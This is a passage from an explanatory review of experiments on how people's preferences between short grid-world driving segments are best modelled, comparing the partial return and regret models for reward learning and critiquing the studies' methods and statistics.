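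When the learned numbers are used as rewards, errors in them can make the van behave badly. If the van can drive in a circle and finish with a positive total, it will circle forever. If every circle has a negative total, it will try to end the episode, even in tasks where it should carry on. The 2023 paper compared using the numbers as rewards with choosing the move with the highest number. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the rule about circles correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those. Including segments that terminated early brought the number for the best move closer to 0, but not all the way.

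This helps to explain why partial return often works in practice, but it applies only loosely to the delivery experiment. There the algorithm had just six numbers, and a move on white road received the same reward whether it led towards the destination or away from it. The partial return model could therefore represent people's preference for the van that was getting closer only as noise. This flaw in how the model describes people would do most harm when there are few preferences to average over. It probably accounts for some of regret's advantage on small training sets, but the published results do not show how much.

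### What the regret model costs

Learning with regret needs fewer preferences but more computation, since the algorithm has to prepare the successor features and estimate values throughout training. Training was also less stable. The loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so Knox and colleagues kept the reward function with the lowest loss from the whole run instead of the final one. They saw no overfitting with a reward function of six numbers, but warn that a more complex one might need separate data to decide when to stop training.

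The researchers also made learning much easier for both models by telling the algorithm in advance which six features could matter, so it only had to learn how much weight to give each. In a task where nobody can list the relevant features, the algorithm would have to learn those as well, and it would be less clear how to choose a useful set of policies. Knox and colleagues suggest several approaches, such as adding new policies during training, but did not test them in this study. Hatgis-Kessell says a later algorithm by Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh, which also interprets preferences as regret, overcomes the computing problem in complex robotics tasks.

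## Later experiments with new participants and different questions

The 2022 results on human choices all come from the same 50 people, who had probably seen regret figures on their practice screens and answered a question about "better behavior". In later experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to choose by whichever formula the learning algorithm assumes, rather than looking for the formula that best describes people. They argue that this would be useful even if researchers could describe human choices perfectly, because learning with another formula might take fewer preferences or less computation.

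Each experiment had a control group, whose choices the researchers did not try to influence. Three of these groups serve as retests of the 2022 finding with new participants.

### Three new control groups

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report how many of the recorded choices a noiseless version of each model predicts. This version always picks the segment with the higher partial return or the lower regret, depending on the model.

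| Control group | People | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery game, training experiment | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Delivery game, question experiment | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Space-themed game | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Regret leads by 13 to 15 percentage points in every group. The participants came from Prolific, another online marketplace for paid studies, and answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" The space-themed game is also played on a grid, but it has a spaceship and different payoffs. An ordinary move subtracts 5, a move into an asteroid field subtracts 15, and reaching Earth adds 50.

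These groups answer two doubts about the 2022 study. One was that the practice screens had taught participants to think in terms of regret. In their appendix, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that the controls in the delivery game saw only the "score so far", which is the partial return. That should have favoured partial return, if it had any effect. (The main text instead describes the training as identical to that of an experiment whose participants also saw regret. The appendix is more specific and so probably right, and the group has published a video of the session that could settle it.)

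The other doubt was whether regret's lead depended on the hand-picked pairs. This time, 428 of the 500 pairs in the delivery game were random three-move segments, and in the other 72, one van ended the episode early. Regret still had a clear lead.

However, both segments in a pair now started from the same position, so their start values cancel out. Regret then ranks the segments by the sum of partial return and end value, exactly as the expected return rule does. The new groups' results are therefore good evidence that people consider what a van can still earn, but they cannot show whether people also consider where it started. The 2022 participants gave the start value only half the weight that regret requires, so removing it may have helped the regret model.

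The accuracy figures also depend on how the researchers counted ties, which they do not explain. Any two three-move paths on plain white road have the same partial return, so the noiseless model predicts no preference between them. If such a pair counts as a wrong prediction whenever the participant prefers one path, partial return can score close to 50% while predicting most of the other pairs correctly. An accuracy of 54% would then not mean that partial return is nearly useless, though its failure to capture differences that people saw would still be a real weakness.

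The groups are small, and the two in the delivery game judged the same set of pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test whether regret's lead within a group was significant, because they were comparing groups. They also removed 20 of the 39 people in the two delivery control groups. The comprehension survey still included the roadblock and brick questions, so it may again have screened out people who look only at immediate losses.

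### A fourth control group that probably reuses the 2022 data

In the experiment that displayed figures to participants, noiseless partial return predicted 48.6% of the control group's choices and noiseless regret 55.9%. This looks like a fourth replication, but the counts suggest that most or all of the data come from the original study:

| | 2022 study | Later control group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 42 in the first round, 8 in the second |
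| First-round preferences | 1,437 | 1,418 |
| Second-round preferences | 375 | 375 |
| Total | 1,812 | 1,793 |

The figure of 375 for 2022 is the total minus the first round. Knox and colleagues printed 311, which now looks like a mistake. If 375 is correct, the two datasets differ by only 19 preferences, all from the first round. The recruitment rules, fee and consent-form error also match.

A few details do not match. In the later paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that the two segments in every first-round pair started in different positions, but in some of the 2022 pairs both segments started in the same position. They also write that they lost the records of the people they filtered out of this experiment, although the 2022 paper gives exact counts. These could be errors in the description. Either way, the match is too close to treat this group as independent evidence.

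### Three ways to influence the choices

The researchers tried to move people towards partial return or regret in three ways.

While choosing between paths, participants saw either each path's partial return or its regret, along with the two best possible scores used to calculate regret. Nobody told them to use these figures.

During training, participants learned to calculate one of the measures and practised on three segments. They then judged six pairs without guidance, learned the rule they were supposed to follow, and judged twelve more with feedback. The researchers also told them what to avoid, such as, in the partial return group, basing a choice on which van looked likely to score more later. In the main task, the researchers named the measure in the question, asking, for example, "which path has the highest score so far?"

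In the rewording experiment, participants had the same training as the controls but answered a different question. The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to favour partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to favour regret. They chose these questions by ranked vote from several wordings they had proposed.

| Method | Target | Control | Influenced group |
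|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The display experiment has the largest gains but is the hardest to interpret. Second-round pairs, in which one van stops early, made up 21% of the control group's data, compared with 46% for the group that saw partial return and 41% for the group that saw regret. Many of these pairs are easy to predict because one van has just earned or lost $50, so some of the gain may come from the different mix of pairs. If the control data do come from the 2022 study, it is also unclear whether the researchers assigned people to the three groups at random.

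The training experiment avoids the first problem because all its groups judged the same pairs. Training raised accuracy by 22 points for partial return but by only 7 for regret. The reported p-value of 0.0025 overstates the certainty of the smaller gain. An ordinary test on the printed percentages gives about 0.02, even when it treats all the answers as independent, though they come from only ten people per group. A separate test on the losses found a significant effect for both measures.

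People who simply said which path they preferred followed regret almost as often as people who had learned to calculate the best possible final score and were then asked to choose by it.

The researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the group trained on partial return, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. Learning about regret may have helped people pass the survey, since it teaches that a loss now can be worth taking. The numbers are small, but they fit the suspicion that the survey favours people who already think this way.

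Asking about immediate outcomes moved people's choices towards partial return, but asking directly about decision-making did not make them follow regret any more often than a neutral question did. This makes it less likely that the phrase "better behavior" produced the 2022 result, although with nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged from a plot that changes in state value still influenced choices even among participants asked about immediate outcomes.

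### Whether participants agreed with the rule

After the training experiment, the researchers asked participants how often they agreed that the path with the higher score on the measure they had learned was always better. On a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"), the average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret. In the space-themed game, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6, a significant difference.

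These ratings are useful because they do not depend on the logistic formula, a scaling factor or the treatment of ties. People who had just spent a session applying partial return thought it often picked the wrong path. Participants may have wanted to please the researchers by agreeing with what they had learned, but both groups had the same reason to do so.

### Training in one game and choosing in another

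A developer usually does not know the reward function of the task for which they want preferences, so they would have to train people on a different task. To test whether such training carries over, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants one of the measures in the delivery game, then introduced the space-themed game and collected their choices in it.

Training in partial return carried over to the new game, where accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 60.0% in the control group. Training in regret had no effect, with accuracy at 72.6% after training and 72.9% in the control group.

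The researchers suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game was too tiring. Participants trained on regret rated their ability to work out the measure at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for partial return. They also found it harder to focus, but on average rated the difficulty at only 2.4 out of 7, where 1 means "very easy". The ratings are therefore better evidence that regret was hard to calculate than that participants were exhausted. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that future training could teach people to judge regret by intuition instead.

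The researchers also remark that untrained participants' choices fitted regret more closely than trained participants' choices fitted partial return. The accuracies show the opposite, with 72.9% for regret in the untrained group and 86.3% for partial return in the trained group. The researchers are presumably referring to the cross-entropy losses, which they publish only as plots.

Both could be true because of the "same" answers. Someone trained on partial return should answer "same" when two paths have equal scores. If the researchers counted this as a correct prediction, it would raise the accuracy, but the loss on such an answer cannot fall below 0.693. The scaling factor may also contribute. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they tried factors up to about 1, but their printed formula only goes up to about 0.10. At that scale, the model gives a path that earns one dollar more a probability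 of only 0.53, however reliably people choose it. Such a limit would usually hurt partial return more, because paths tend to differ more in regret than in partial return.

### Reward functions learned from these choices

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also learned reward functions from each group's choices, to see whether people who followed a model more closely produced better data for it. They compared how often the learned function led to near-optimal driving, but judged the differences from plots without a significance test.

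The displayed figures helped both models. Training in regret helped the regret model, but training in partial return made the partial return model do worse than on the control group's choices. The researchers attributed this to the constant that partial return cannot identify from segments of equal length, since the data contained too few pairs that reveal it. When they added 50 simulated answers about pairs in which one van reaches the destination early, the partial return model performed better on every group's data, which supports their explanation.

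In an earlier version of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also noted that, with larger training sets, the partial return model learned best from people trained on regret. This fits the group's 2023 finding that an algorithm can learn good behaviour from regret-based choices even when it wrongly assumes they are based on partial return. They have not tested whether the same mechanism explains both results.

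In the space-themed game, training in regret did not make people follow regret more often, yet their choices produced better reward functions than the control group's. The same happened in the delivery game with the question about decision-making. Closer agreement with the model cannot explain either improvement. With nine or ten people per group, chance differences between the groups' answers could have produced both.

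### A grid with random tunnels

Change in expected return counts luck and regret does not, so the two can differ only in a game that involves chance. To separate them, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery game. A van that enters one tunnel comes out of another, chosen at random, at no extra cost. Entering is a good decision when the van is far from its destination and has much to gain, and a bad one when it is close.

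If a distant van enters a tunnel and comes out even farther away, its regret is zero but its change in expected return is negative.

Ten control participants answered "Which path do you prefer?" Noiseless regret predicted 65.9% of their choices, and noiseless change in expected return predicted 67.8%. The difference is too small to favour either measure. The experiment is a weak test of the two measures, because they can disagree only on pairs in which a van enters a tunnel, and the researchers do not report the accuracy on those pairs alone. They also do not report the accuracy of partial return, so the experiment does not retest the 2022 comparison.

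Rewording the question did not distinguish between the measures either. The question about decision-making lowered regret's accuracy to 61.2%. A question meant to favour change in expected return, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", raised that measure's accuracy to 69.4%. Neither change was significant, but the second question made the choices significantly more likely under the regret model, which the researchers had not intended. This experiment cannot determine whether people judge by decisions, by outcomes or by some mixture.

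### How other researchers responded

Other researchers accept that people look beyond the rewards inside a segment, but question how much the regret model assumes people know. Marklund and Van Roy object that people may have mistaken beliefs about what follows a segment. This objection does not conflict with the results from the new control groups. If people understand the game and expect the best possible driving after the segment, Marklund and Van Roy's model ranks two segments with the same start exactly as regret does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discuss this model but leave testing it to future work.

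Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, raise a different problem. They cite the 2022 study as evidence that human preferences also depend on how a segment ends, which partial return leaves out. However, they object that a person may not know the best policy and so cannot estimate how far a segment falls short of it. Their own model, leaving aside discounting and errors in people's estimates, is:

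score = reward before the last move + expected total from the last move onward under the current policy

The current policy is that of the agent the person is watching, so they need to predict only how this agent will continue, not how the best possible agent would. Suppose a van has just driven three cells away from the destination. Regret is calculated on the assumption that the van could now turn round and take the best route, so the regret for the detour is 6. Someone who expects the van to keep wandering would judge the same path much more harshly.

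Like Marklund and Van Roy's objection, this one matters more for tasks such as controlling a robot than for the delivery game. But the alternative is also hard for people to use, because three moves reveal little about how an agent usually behaves, and the agent's behaviour changes during training. Assmus and colleagues compared their algorithm with other training methods on simulated robots and a language model. Those comparisons measure how well the algorithm trains an agent, not whether its formula predicts human choices better than regret does.
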